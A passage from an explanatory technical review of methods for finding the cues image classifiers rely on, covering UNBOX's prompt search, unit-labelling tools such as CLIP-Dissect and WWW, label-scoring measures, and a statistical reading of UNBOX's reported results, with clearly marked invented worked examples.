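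When a prompt scores at least 0.01, UNBOX stores it and splits it into words. It drops words such as "the" and "and", then tests each remaining word by generating a picture from that word alone. It keeps the five highest-scoring words, which the feedback agent can use as hints. When the search ends, UNBOX returns these words as the descriptors, ranked by their individual scores. In a ten-class comparison of UNBOX's components, the full method did much better than the versions without this store.

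### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose the target is "snorkel" and α is 0.5. The prompts and scores below are invented, and so is the boundary between "moderate" and "micro". The moving average starts at the first score.

| Step | Prompt | Score | Earlier average | Trend | Intensity | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a picture of a random object | 0.0004 | none | none | 0.0096 | begin with a single centred subject |
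| 1 | a red ball on a plain background | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | −0.0002, down | 0.0098, strong | change the subject and setting |
| 2 | a swimmer wearing goggles in a pool | 0.0060 | 0.0003 | +0.0057, up | 0.0040, moderate | keep the direction but make further changes |
| 3 | a diver with a mask among fish in the blue sea | 0.3100 | 0.0032 | +0.3069, up | 0, micro | make small adjustments |

The red ball scores slightly lower than the random object. Both scores are tiny, and the difference may be due to chance, but it is large enough to count as a decline. The feedback agent suggests a new subject, and the language model happens to propose a swimmer. The score rises thirtyfold but is still too low for the prompt to enter the store.

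The step 3 prompt does enter the store, so UNBOX tests its words one by one. Suppose "diver" scores 0.22, "mask" 0.004, "sea" 0.003, "fish" 0.001 and "blue" 0.0005. All five go on the list because there are no better words yet. "Mask" scores poorly because the generator draws a carnival mask, and "sea" scores poorly because it draws an empty coastline, which the classifier labels "seashore", another ImageNet class.

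In step 4, the updater adds "snorkel" to the prompt and the score rises to 0.84. On its own, "snorkel" scores 0.93. It moves to the top of the list, and "blue" drops out. The list is now "snorkel", "diver", "mask", "sea" and "fish".

This list is plausible, but its order comes from testing each descriptor separately. The sea might have raised the score in step 3, but it would still rank near the bottom because a picture of an empty sea doesn't resemble a snorkel photograph.

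### What the settings favour

The entry threshold of 0.01 is only ten times the probability each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would get if the classifier divided its probability evenly. A prompt can pass it even when the classifier gives "scuba diver" a probability of 0.90, so words from pictures of a neighbouring class can reach the list. Better words may replace them later, but UNBOX sets no minimum score for words, so some of the five may have little connection with the class after a poor search. For datasets with only two classes, where 0.01 would admit almost any prompt, Carnemolla and colleagues raise the threshold to 0.9.

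The intensity Iₜ depends on the same threshold of 0.01. It is zero for any score above that, so scores of 0.02 and 0.90 both fall into the category for small adjustments. The feedback agent has instructions to explore if the score falls or stays flat for at least three steps. But if the score keeps rising, the search will tend to refine the first kind of scene that passed 0.01. For "dog sled", this could mean many variations on huskies and few attempts at a sled without dogs. The store of best words reduces this problem, but it can only keep words the search has already tried.

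Chance also affects UNBOX more than the activation scores, which use 100 pictures per prompt. UNBOX scores each prompt on one picture and, as Carnemolla and colleagues describe it, each word on one picture too. Because it keeps the highest scores from many trials, it tends to select words whose picture happened to score high. An auditor could reduce this bias by generating 100 new pictures for each of the final five words and ranking the words again.

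Testing each word separately also favours certain kinds of words. Nouns that make the generator draw the whole object usually do well, as do words such as "snorkelling", which brings in a person, equipment and water. Words for colours, materials or backgrounds often do badly, even if they matter in combination with other things. Testing words separately also splits two-word class names, so "horizontal bar" becomes "horizontal" and "bar", and the generator may draw a pub for "bar".

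### Stopping when the classifier recognises the class

A search ends early if the classifier picks the target class for ten generated pictures in a row. How quickly this happens depends on how reliably the classifier recognises the pictures. If the prompt stayed the same and each picture had an independent chance q of success, the average number of pictures needed would be (1 − q¹⁰) / ((1 − q) q¹⁰):

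| Chance of success per picture | Average number of pictures until ten successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19 |
| 80% | 42 |
| 70% | 115 |
| 60% | 411 |
| 50% | 2,046 |

These figures are only a rough guide because UNBOX changes the prompt between pictures, but they show how differently the rule can treat two classes. In the DEXTER experiments, the classifier recognised all 100 pictures from "A picture of a tiger" but only 56 from "A picture of a ski". UNBOX uses a different generator and classifier, but if the same rates applied, a search that reached "tiger" would probably end ten pictures later. A search that reached "ski" would probably continue, and further changes to the prompt might add snow, a slope or a skier.

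So the stopping rule favours the class name over its context when the name alone is enough for recognition. A list for "tiger" that doesn't mention grass is weak evidence that the classifier ignores grass, because the search may have stopped before trying "grass". Other parts of UNBOX also favour the object over its context. The opening instruction asks for a single centred subject on a plain background, the updater tends to keep the existing subject, and the single-word test favours names of whole objects.

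However, the rule doesn't require the class name, so a search can also stop at a scene without the object if the classifier recognises the class ten times in a row. Carnemolla and colleagues report that water, waves and marine animals often triggered "snorkel" in ResNet50. The classifier and the language model's proposals both affect which description comes first. An auditor could separate the two effects by continuing the search after recognition, or by banning the class name and its synonyms and checking whether the remaining words still produce recognisable pictures.

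If the classifier never recognises ten pictures in a row, the search ends after 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 processors, so a class can take up to about four hours and ten minutes. An audit of all 1,000 ImageNet classes could take up to 174 days on the same machine. A search that runs out of steps still returns its highest-scoring words, and the list may look like one from a search that stopped early. An auditor should therefore record how each search ended, especially for difficult classes such as "howler monkey".

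Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a search over a whole class can average out spurious cues. When they look for biases, they therefore also have LLaVA list five visual details in each generated picture that scores highly. The most frequent details across the search become the descriptors. This can pick up backgrounds that would fail the single-word test, but it also picks up anything the generator often adds to its pictures.

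## Naming a classifier's internal units with probe images

UNBOX's search uses only the class probabilities. A researcher with white-box access can also read the network's internal units and try to name each one. Usually, the researcher shows the network a set of photographs, called probe images, records how strongly each unit responds to each photograph, and picks the word that best fits the unit's responses. If a unit responds strongly to photographs of the sea and weakly to everything else, "sea" is a reasonable label. The labels of the units that contribute most to a class can then describe that class.

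### Matching a unit to a word

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the first automatic method of this kind. They used photographs in which annotators had labelled the pixels with objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. A unit in a convolutional network produces a grid of values, one for each region of the picture, so its response has a location. The method marks the places where the unit's value is among its highest 0.5 percent across all the photographs. It then compares them with the places that carry a given label:

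IoU = (area where the unit is active and the label applies) / (area where at least one of these is true)

Both areas are totals over all the photographs. Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The unit gets a label if the IoU is above 0.04.

A unit that is active on only 0.5 percent of the total area can't overlap much with anything large, so even this low threshold can be hard to meet. Suppose water covers 10 percent of the total area and a unit is active only on water. Its IoU is 0.5/10, or 0.05, so it barely qualifies. If water covered 20 percent, the IoU would be 0.025 and the unit would not get the water label. The rule can therefore miss units that detect things filling much of the picture, which matters because many spurious cues are backgrounds.

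A network could spread a concept over many units, so Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are the right thing to label by comparing them with random combinations of units. The extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that single units were significantly more interpretable than expected if the choice of units were arbitrary.

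Network Dissection is now mainly a historical reference point, because labelling pixels is expensive and the method can only return concepts that the annotators labelled. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the annotators with CLIP, the model that scores how well a text fits an image. CLIP-Dissect takes any set of photographs and any list of words (20,000 common English words in most of their experiments) and works as follows:

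1. CLIP scores every word against every photograph.
2. The program records each unit's average activation for every photograph.
3. For each unit, the program picks the word whose CLIP scores best match the unit's activations.

There are several ways to do the third step. The simplest is to treat the activations and a word's CLIP scores as two vectors and compute their cosine, but this worked badly, probably because it gives too much weight to photographs that hardly activate the unit. A better rule uses only the set B of photographs that activate the unit most:

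score(t) = ln P(t | B) − λ ln P(t)

P(t | B) is the product of the probabilities that CLIP gives word t for the photographs in B. P(t) is the average of the same product over all units in the layer, so it measures how well the word fits a typical unit. The setting λ determines how strongly the rule penalises words that fit many units.

In this example with invented numbers, a unit responds most to three photographs: a diver with a breathing tube, a swimmer and an empty bay. There are only three words to choose from, and λ is 1.

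| Word | Diver | Swimmer | Empty bay | Product, P(t given B) | Typical unit, P(t) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snorkel | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 2.48 |
| sea | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 1.10 |
| outdoors | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.020 | −1.61 |

"Sea" fits the three photographs better, but it also fits many other units, so the label is "snorkel", even though the unit responds strongly to a bay with no snorkel in it. With λ at 0.6, the two words would score almost the same, and without the penalty "sea" would score higher. The penalty usefully removes uninformative words like "outdoors", but it can also replace an ordinary background word with a more distinctive word for something that often appears in front of that background.

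Oikarinen and Weng's preferred version of the rule gives gradually decreasing weights to the hundred photographs that activate a unit most strongly and ignores the rest, instead of using a fixed set B. They used it to label every unit in five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while UNBOX can take hours for one class.

*WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024) uses a simpler score and allows a unit to have several labels. It averages each word's CLIP cosine with the photographs that activate the unit most, then subtracts the average cosine of an empty phrase such as "a photo of". It keeps every word that scores above a fixed fraction of the best word's score. Suppose "sea", "snorkel" and "boat" have average cosines of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.25, and the fraction is 0.95. Without the subtraction, the cut-off would be 0.285, and both "sea" and "snorkel" would pass. If the empty phrase has an average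 cosine of 0.20, the scores become 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05, the cut-off is 0.095, and only "sea" passes. Subtracting the same amount from every word keeps their order but makes the selection stricter. The score doesn't penalize words that fit many units.

Newer methods rely more on generative models. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to label internal units iteratively, in a search closely related to UNBOX's. If a unit responds to several unrelated things, the search may follow only one of them, and it works poorly in fields such as medical imaging if those models don't know the subject. Both limitations probably apply to UNBOX too. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) examines whether labels improve when the labelling model also receives contrasting examples. It covers the channels of ResNet-50 and features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained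 to separate a layer's activity into more interpretable components.

### From unit labels to a class description

CLIP-Dissect and WWW label individual units, but UNBOX's comparison needs five words for each class, so Carnemolla and colleagues took the labels of the top four units in the layer before the output and added the label of the class output. They don't state how they ranked the units. The ranking could use the weights that connect each unit to the class, or it could use WWW's own method, which averages each unit's estimated contribution over photographs of the class. The two rankings can differ because a unit with a large weight contributes little if it rarely responds.

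The comparison uses vocabularies of 20,000 words for CLIP-Dissect and 80,000 for WWW, the same sizes as in the original papers. However, Carnemolla and colleagues describe the first as coming from WordNet, a dictionary database, and the second as the most frequent English words. The original papers used common English words for CLIP-Dissect and about 80,000 WordNet nouns for WWW. This may be a mistake in the write-up. If not, both methods were run with different vocabularies from the ones in their original papers.

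It is also unclear how many probe images the two methods had. Carnemolla and colleagues used ImageNet's validation set, which contains 50 photographs per class that are not used in training. They say they restricted it to the 30 test classes for their evaluations. If the restriction also applied to the probe images, the methods had about 1,500 instead of 50,000. CLIP-Dissect's preferred rule uses the 100 photographs that activate each unit most strongly. For the "snorkel" output, at most 50 of these could be snorkel photographs. With the restricted set, the rest would come from classes such as "cello" and "tank", whereas many could have come from related classes such as "scuba diver" with the full set.

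The class output gives the two methods an advantage if the standard is similarity to the class name. When Oikarinen and Weng limited the vocabulary to the 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect found the correct name for 95 percent of ResNet-50's outputs. One of the five words is therefore likely to be the class name or close to it, if the vocabulary contains such a word.

The other four words are less predictable. In another experiment, Oikarinen and Weng found the unit that contributed most to each prediction, took its CLIP-Dissect label and guessed the class with the most similar name. The guess was correct for 10.28 percent of the photographs. This is far above the 0.1 percent expected by chance with 1,000 classes, but the label of the most important unit still usually doesn't identify the class. Oikarinen and Weng note that the most important unit often has a completely different role. This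 can be useful to an auditor, who wants to find things like a "water" unit that contributes to "snorkel", but it counts against the method in a comparison with class names.

### Why the labels might be worse for the ViT

Both methods do much worse on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet50 in the UNBOX evaluation. The similarity between CLIP-Dissect's five words and the class name falls from 0.77 to 0.27, and WWW's falls from 0.60 to 0.40. Carnemolla and colleagues suggest that methods based on internal units may generalise poorly across different kinds of network.

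The results from Ahn and colleagues suggest a narrower explanation. They labelled the class outputs of both kinds of network and compared the labels with the class names. With WordNet nouns, CLIP-Dissect's average cosine similarity was 0.68 for ResNet-50 and 0.69 for ViT-B/16, and WWW's was 0.69 and 0.70. Neither method scored lower on ViT-B/16, though these cosines aren't directly comparable with UNBOX's because Ahn and colleagues used a different text model. If the class outputs of both networks are equally easy to name, the problem probably lies with the four hidden units or how the UNBOX team selected them.

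One possible reason is that the activations of the units before the output can be negative in ViT-B/16 but not in ResNet50. In ResNet50, a unit raises a class score only if it is active and has a positive weight. In ViT-B/16, a negative activation multiplied by a negative weight also raises the score. For a unit with a negative weight, the photographs with the highest activation would show what lowers the score instead of what raises it. A ranking by contribution could select many such units, and both methods would label them from the wrong photographs.

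The labels may also be accurate but differ from the class name. Oikarinen and Weng informally observed in a few units that the most interpretable ones near the end of a ViT-B/16 tended to respond to places, such as kitchens and highways, although the network was trained on object labels. If this holds more widely, four of the five words for an object class could name its surroundings, and they would score poorly against the class name even if the classifier depended on those surroundings. Separate scores for the class output and the hidden units would help to settle this, but Carnemolla and colleagues give only a combined score.

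### Translating text into the classifier's features

Researchers can also learn a translation between text and the classifier's features instead of labelling units. SING and the 2023 method Text-to-Concept both learn a linear map from the classifier's features to CLIP's image vectors. The researcher passes a set of images through the classifier and CLIP, fits the map to the pairs of vectors, and can then compare any text with the translated features. This requires images but no captions.

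Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, found a way to do without images as well. The classifier scores each class by multiplying a picture's features, f, by that class's own list of weights, w, so the network already contains 1,000 vectors with known names. Sammani and Deligiannis turn each name into a phrase such as "an image of a tench", convert it into a vector with a text model and train a small network to predict w from that vector. The training minimises

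L = Σ (1 − cos(ŵ, w))

where ŵ is the predicted list and the sum runs over all the classes. The training takes about ten seconds. After that, the small network can turn any text into a vector in the classifier's feature space, and the cosine between this vector and f measures how well the text fits the picture. They tested the method on 38 classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers.

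A language model writes the explanation by completing a sentence word by word, and at each step the program steers it towards words whose vectors fit f. In one example, a classifier mistakes a leatherback turtle for a volcano, and the generated sentence mentions a bright red glow. This suggests that the classifier has trouble with changes in colour.

The method needs the weights and the class names, so the snorkel auditor can't use it. Sammani and Deligiannis also acknowledge that there may be no unique correct mapping and that the small network has to generalise from only 1,000 examples. The network places an unfamiliar word by its similarity to the class names it was trained on. This helps with rare names, because the text model may not associate "tench" with fish, but the classifier's weights for "tench" are close to those for "goldfish". It could also mislead an auditor about a word such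 as "sea", which isn't a class name. The position of "sea" depends on which class names are similar to it in the text model. If these include "snorkel" and "scuba diver", "sea" could end up close to the snorkel weights even in a classifier that doesn't use water as a cue.

The method also uses CLIP to choose the final sentence. It generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest CLIP score, to avoid reusing the measure that guided the search. But the classifier doesn't affect this score, so the choice will tend to favour a sentence that describes the scene well over one that names the classifier's real cue.

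### How a label depends on the probe images

A unit's label depends on the photographs a researcher uses as well as on the unit. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, cite earlier work by Ramaswamy and colleagues for the point that explanations can change with the probe images and the available vocabulary. Oikarinen and Weng's own results show how large the effect can be. They labelled the class outputs of the same ResNet-50 with three sets of probe images:

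| Probe images | Correct class names, out of 1,000 options | Average cosine with the class name, 20,000 common words |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 95.0% | 0.53 |
| Broden (Network Dissection's labelled photographs) | 70.5% | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 categories) | 46.2% | 0.37 |

The network was the same each time, so changing the probe images alone halved the share of correct labels. With ImageNet photographs, expanding the vocabulary from 3,000 common words to 20,000 raised the average cosine from 0.42 to 0.53. These class outputs are also the easiest units to label, because each has a name that the researchers know.

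CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, but CLIP-Dissect still used it to find the right breed for 46 of 118 dog outputs and the right species for 22 of 59 bird outputs. It identified two heron outputs from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. The pictures that activate a heron output most are presumably the ones that look most like herons, and CLIP detects the same resemblance. This helps researchers who have no suitable photographs, but it also means a label can name something that appears in none of the probe images.

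CLIP-Dissect also mislabels simple features as the things that usually have them. In an early layer of ResNet-50, it labelled several units "snorkeling", while the methods it was compared with gave labels such as "blue objects" or "green objects". Early layers mostly respond to colours and simple patterns, so these units probably don't detect snorkeling. It also labelled an early unit in a larger ResNet "zebra", though the unit was probably responding to stripes, and it missed a unit that responded to white backgrounds.

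Even a good label may describe only part of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng found that labels tended to fit the 0.1 percent of photographs a unit responded to most strongly, but the top 1 and 5 percent often showed things only slightly related to the label. They point out that some of this is to be expected, because the probe set contains few photographs of each specific concept.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to measure how stable a label is. The researcher makes many new probe sets by drawing photographs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then runs the labelling method on each one and counts how often each label comes up. If 62 of 100 sets give "sea", 30 give "snorkel" and 8 give something else, the label is "sea" with a confidence of 62 percent. This works with any labelling method and would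 reveal labels that depend on a handful of photographs. It can't reveal a problem that all the new sets share. For example, if snorkels and the sea always appear together in the original photographs, they will also appear together in every new set.

Another way to check a label is to test it on new photographs. Dalal and colleagues did this for networks that classify pictures of crops, using measured image properties such as texture and edges instead of words. They tested 48,013 pairs of a unit and a property, and 27.4 percent held up on photographs they had set aside. The rate averaged 40.2 percent in the middle layers and 12.0 percent in the deep ones. Deep units tend to respond to whole objects and scenes, which these properties describe poorly, so the lower rate may be weak evidence against labels for the hidden units in UNBOX's comparison, which come from the end of the network.

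The study also compared these rates with how well the networks could classify patches that were mostly background. Cassava, the dataset where this context effect was strong, had the lowest rate of confirmed pairs (19.2 percent), and sugarcane, where the effect was moderate, had the highest (40.5 percent). So a network can depend heavily on context without having many units that are easy to describe.

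### How researchers score the labels

The most common way to score a label is to show people the photographs that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and Weng did this for CLIP-Dissect, and the average score corresponded to good descriptions for about 65.5 percent of the units. In a larger study with paid online raters, the labels averaged 3.57 out of 5. Randomly chosen labels still averaged 2.61, so the ratings were noisy.

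Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this kind of rating has a more basic flaw. In their example, a unit that responds to pets is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It activates for the dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of the activating pictures that fit the label, and precision is the share of the pictures fitting the label that activate the unit.

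| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to all pets and nothing else, people who see only the activating pictures would rate "animal" as highly as "pet", because they are measuring recall, the share of those pictures that a label fits. Precision, the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit, rates "dog" as highly as "pet". Of the three measures, only intersection over union (IoU) rates "pet" above both, because it penalizes labels that are too broad or too narrow.

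Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. Both start with a correct label and a record of which pictures it applies to. The missing-labels test removes the label from half of those pictures at random, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds the label to random pictures until the number of labelled pictures has doubled, which imitates one that is too general. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passes if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from zero to one, for more than 90 percent of units in every version of the tests. They ran the tests on vision and language models and on idealised units.

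Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarises the trade-off between them). The table gives the share of real units for which the score dropped, for a selection of measures:

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
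| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% | fails |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | inconclusive |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |

Most failures occur because the concepts are rare. If a class makes up one in 1,000 pictures, a perfect label has an accuracy of 1. Applying the label to twice as many pictures only lowers its accuracy to 0.999, because it is still right about all the others. The result for WPMI, the type of score CLIP-Dissect uses to choose its words, depended on the settings. IoU, which Network Dissection used in 2017, passes both tests but needs pictures with reliable labels.

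Passing is a minimum requirement. For example, Oikarinen and colleagues warn that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. Their result also doesn't validate UNBOX's scores, because their cosine compares a unit's activations with the presence of a concept across many pictures, while UNBOX's compares two texts.

They also checked how well each measure picked out the correct label for units with a known function, such as class outputs. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall. Like the comparisons by Oikarinen and Weng and by Ahn and colleagues, this check treats the class name as the correct label. That is reasonable for ranking methods over many classes, but it is a problem when searching for spurious cues. If the "snorkel" output really responds to the sea, these comparisons would mark the accurate label "sea" as wrong.

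CoSy, a test from Kopf and colleagues in 2024, checks a unit's proposed label without labelled photographs. An image generator draws pictures of the label, and the test measures whether the unit responds more strongly to them than to other pictures. It measures both the difference between the average activations and the chance that a picture of the label activates the unit more than another picture does (the inverse AUC). Both measures fail the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this is a general limitation of tests with generated pictures. The only thing known about a generated picture's content is what the researcher asked for, so nobody knows which of the other pictures also fit the label. The measures that can be used without this information favour labels that are too specific.

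The same limitation applies to the activation score in DEXTER and the single-word test in UNBOX. Both start with a description and check whether the classifier responds to pictures of it, which measures a form of precision. Adding sharks to the snorkel prompt raised the activation score, but most photographs the classifier labels "snorkel" may contain no sharks. The snorkel auditor could check this without access to the weights by collecting real photographs, keeping those the classifier labels "snorkel", and counting how many contain sharks.

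## Agreement with words taken from the training images

Carnemolla and colleagues had the ImageNet training photographs, so they could check UNBOX's descriptors against them. An auditor of a closed service can't do this, but success on open classifiers would be a reason to trust descriptors from closed ones. For each of the 30 test classes, the comparison works as follows:

1. The captioning model LLaVA describes 100 of the class's training photographs.
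2. The researchers drop words such as "the" and others with little meaning, and keep the most frequent of the rest. These keywords, called data-derived descriptors, serve as the reference answer.
3. They join the top five keywords into one text and the method's top five descriptors into another.
4. T5-XL, a text model, turns both texts into vectors, and the researchers compare the vectors by their cosine.

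A companion test uses the class name in place of the keywords. DEXTER and UNBOX can return different words from run to run, so their scores are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | Keywords, ResNet50 | Keywords, ViT-B/16 | Class name, ResNet50 | Class name, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBOX | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.45 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.09 | 0.49 ± 0.04 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
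| DEXTER | 0.49 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| WWW | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In both tests, UNBOX ranks second to CLIP-Dissect on ResNet50 and first on ViT-B/16, although it has the least access. Carnemolla and colleagues conclude from the keyword scores that its descriptors reflect the training distribution and are not just plausible guesses. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on what they measure.

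### Cosine or accuracy?

Carnemolla and colleagues describe the scores as similarities, but they also call UNBOX's 0.64 for class names an "accuracy". They write that a good method's descriptors should be closer to the correct class name than to unrelated ones. This suggests that they compared each list with all 30 references and counted a class as correct if its own reference was the closest. A score of 0.63 would then mean 19 correct classes out of 30. They don't describe such a step, but the numbers support this inference.

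The score of 0.03 for random words is what guessing would produce, since one in 30 is 0.033. It would be surprisingly low for a cosine. *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* (Yüksel) lists scores from a competition that used the cube of the cosine from a T5 sentence model. The vague prompt "Make this text better" scored 0.62 against "Convert this text into a sea shanty", which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.85. Random words would presumably score lower, since these two prompts share words, but a cosine of 0.03 seems unlikely.

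With 30 classes, an accuracy has to be a multiple of 1/30, such as 0.60, 0.63 or 0.67 when rounded to two decimals. All eight scores for CLIP-Dissect and WWW in the table fit this pattern (0.77 is 23/30 and 0.27 is 8/30, for example). Only 31 of the 101 two-decimal numbers from 0 to 1 do, so if all 101 were equally likely, eight scores would all fit by chance about once in 13,000 times. In a smaller comparison with ten classes, all six text scores are exact tenths.

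The scores are probably accuracies, although two details fit that reading less well. If every run's score is a multiple of 1/30, the average of three runs can't be 0.45, because the nearest possible averages round to 0.44 and 0.46. The smallest standard deviation above zero would also be about 0.016, but DEXTER has three entries of 0.01. Rounding each run before averaging could explain the 0.45, and reporting standard errors instead of standard deviations could explain the 0.01 entries.

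### How secure the rankings are

If the accuracies are measured over 30 classes, the methods differ by only a few classes. An accuracy of 0.63 over 30 classes has a standard error of √(0.63 × 0.37 / 30), or about 0.09. The accuracy on a larger set of similar classes could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.78, and three runs on the same classes don't narrow this range.

All the methods were tested on the same classes, so a fairer comparison of two methods uses only the classes where one succeeds and the other fails. If the two are equally good, each of these classes is like a coin toss. On ResNet50 with keywords, CLIP-Dissect is correct for 22 classes and UNBOX for about 19. Even if UNBOX succeeded on none of the classes that CLIP-Dissect missed, the two would differ on only about three classes, and three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The lead must be at least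 six classes for this probability to fall below the usual 5 percent, and even then it can do so only if the trailing method succeeds on few or none of the classes that the leader missed.

UNBOX's lead over WWW on ResNet50 is about six classes. This lead is statistically significant if UNBOX won six classes and lost none (p = 0.03), but not if it won nine and lost three (p = 0.15). On ViT-B/16, UNBOX is only three or four classes ahead of DEXTER and four or five ahead of CLIP-Dissect. Its second place on ResNet50 and first place on ViT-B/16 are therefore both uncertain.

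Some results are much more certain. Every method does far better than guessing, so the descriptors carry information about the classes. CLIP-Dissect also gets 22 classes right on ResNet50 but only 9 on ViT-B/16, a difference too large to be due to chance no matter how much the two sets of classes overlap.

### A list that only names the object

A method can do well in the keyword test without describing the photographs. To see how, replace T5-XL with a simpler rule in which only identical words count as similar. The cosine between two lists of five different words is then the number of shared words divided by five. Suppose the captions produce these keywords:

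- For "snorkel": snorkel, person, mask, water, swimming.
- For "bathing cap": cap, woman, pool, water, swimming.

Suppose two methods describe the class "snorkel". The first lists only the object, its parts and its use. The second lists five things, all from the surroundings and all visible in most of the snorkel photographs.

| Descriptors for "snorkel" | Cosine with the snorkel keywords | Cosine with the bathing cap keywords | Class chosen |
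|---|---|---|---|
| snorkel, tube, mouthpiece, valve, breathing | 0.2 | 0 | snorkel |
| water, swimming, sea, woman, sky | 0.4 | 0.6 | bathing cap |

The first list passes because of one word, although it gives no information about what else the photographs show. An auditor would learn more about the photographs from the second list, which also has a higher cosine similarity to the snorkel keywords. It fails because it is even more similar to another class's keywords.

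Scoring with T5-XL also counts related words, so "sea" would count towards "water". But a related word may raise the score much less than an exact match. In Yüksel's example, "Convert this text into a shanty" scored 0.90 against the sea shanty prompt, while "Convert this text into song lyrics" scored 0.61. The song lyrics prompt is similar in meaning to the sea shanty prompt, yet it scored slightly lower than "Make this text better".

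The actual keyword lists probably contain many class names, because a caption for a photograph of a tiger will usually mention a tiger. Consistent with this, the keyword scores and class-name scores have a correlation of about 0.90 across the four methods and two classifiers. The scores of UNBOX, CLIP-Dissect and DEXTER differ by little more than one class between the two tests. Only WWW does clearly worse with keywords, by five classes on ResNet50 and four on ViT-B/16. Its vocabulary is four times the size of CLIP-Dissect's, which may lead it to choose words that are close in meaning to the class name but rare in captions.

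UNBOX's keyword score is about the same as its class-name score on ResNet50 and slightly lower on ViT-B/16. The keyword score might be higher if UNBOX recovered a lot of context in addition to the class name. However, these scores are only weak evidence that it didn't, because caption keywords overlap more between classes than class names do, which makes the keyword test harder and could hide a gain.

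Carnemolla and colleagues point out that a low class-name score may reflect a real bias in the classifier. If ViT-B/16 responds to typing scenes for "space bar", an accurate descriptor will be far from the class name. This objection is fair, and it also means that a high score can't confirm accuracy, because a method that returned "space" and "bar" for this classifier would score well and miss the bias. The objection applies less to the keyword test, since photographs of space bars presumably show keyboards and the captions would mention them. Separate results for the 15 core and 15 spurious classes would help show whether context explains the low scores. If it does, the class-name score should fall more than the keyword score for the spurious classes.

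### Removing the class name

The keyword test mixes label meaning with data attributes. A direct way to separate the two is to remove the class name and its synonyms from both lists before comparing them. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, report that names of people, places and organisations bias how text models judge the similarity between texts, and they propose anonymising the texts. A class name is an ordinary noun, so their result doesn't carry over directly, but the remedy is similar.

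In the invented example, once "snorkel" is removed, the first list shares no words with either set of keywords, so it no longer succeeds. The rule for removal has to be fixed in advance because there are many borderline cases. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, which groups synonyms, and using those groups would remove "sledge" as well as "sled". It is less clear whether to remove "huskies" for "dog sled" or "scuba" for "snorkel". Class names such as "patio" and "library" describe settings, so removing them also removes legitimate answers.

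The researchers would also need longer lists. UNBOX keeps only five words, so removing the name and two synonyms would leave two. They could store 20 words and take the best five that remain, or ban the name during the search. For CLIP-Dissect and WWW, the simplest option would be to drop the class output's label and use only hidden units.

Removing names doesn't fix the second list in the example, which still has a cosine of 0.45 for the snorkel keywords and 0.67 for the bathing cap keywords after "cap" is removed too. Both classes have water and swimmers in their photographs, so a correct description of one may fit the other better. Choosing the right class out of 30 is therefore a poor test of whether a description is true. Checking each descriptor separately would be better, reporting how many of the 100 captions mention it alongside the rate for the other classes. If 80 of 100 snorkel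 captions mention water and 10 percent of the others do, then "water" describes the data correctly, even if the bathing cap captions mention it just as often.

A useful control would be to score each class name alone as if it were a method's output. If class names such as "snorkel" and "tiger" scored about 0.63 against the keywords, UNBOX's result would require no information about the photographs beyond their labels.

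Even a good result without names would not show that the descriptors depend on this particular training set. Snorkel photographs from almost any source show water, for example. A stricter test would use two classifiers with the same labels but different training images, and check whether the descriptors change accordingly. Carnemolla and colleagues did something close to this for DEXTER, comparing reports on face classifiers with reports made from the training images.

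### The ten-class comparison

Carnemolla and colleagues also used both text comparisons to test which parts of UNBOX matter. They ran three versions on ten classes. The first had neither the store of best prompts and words nor the intensity signal, which indicates how large a change the language model should make. The second had only the intensity signal, and the third was the full method. The final column below comes from a comparison with validation photographs.

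| Version | Class name | Caption keywords | Validation photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No store, no intensity signal | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
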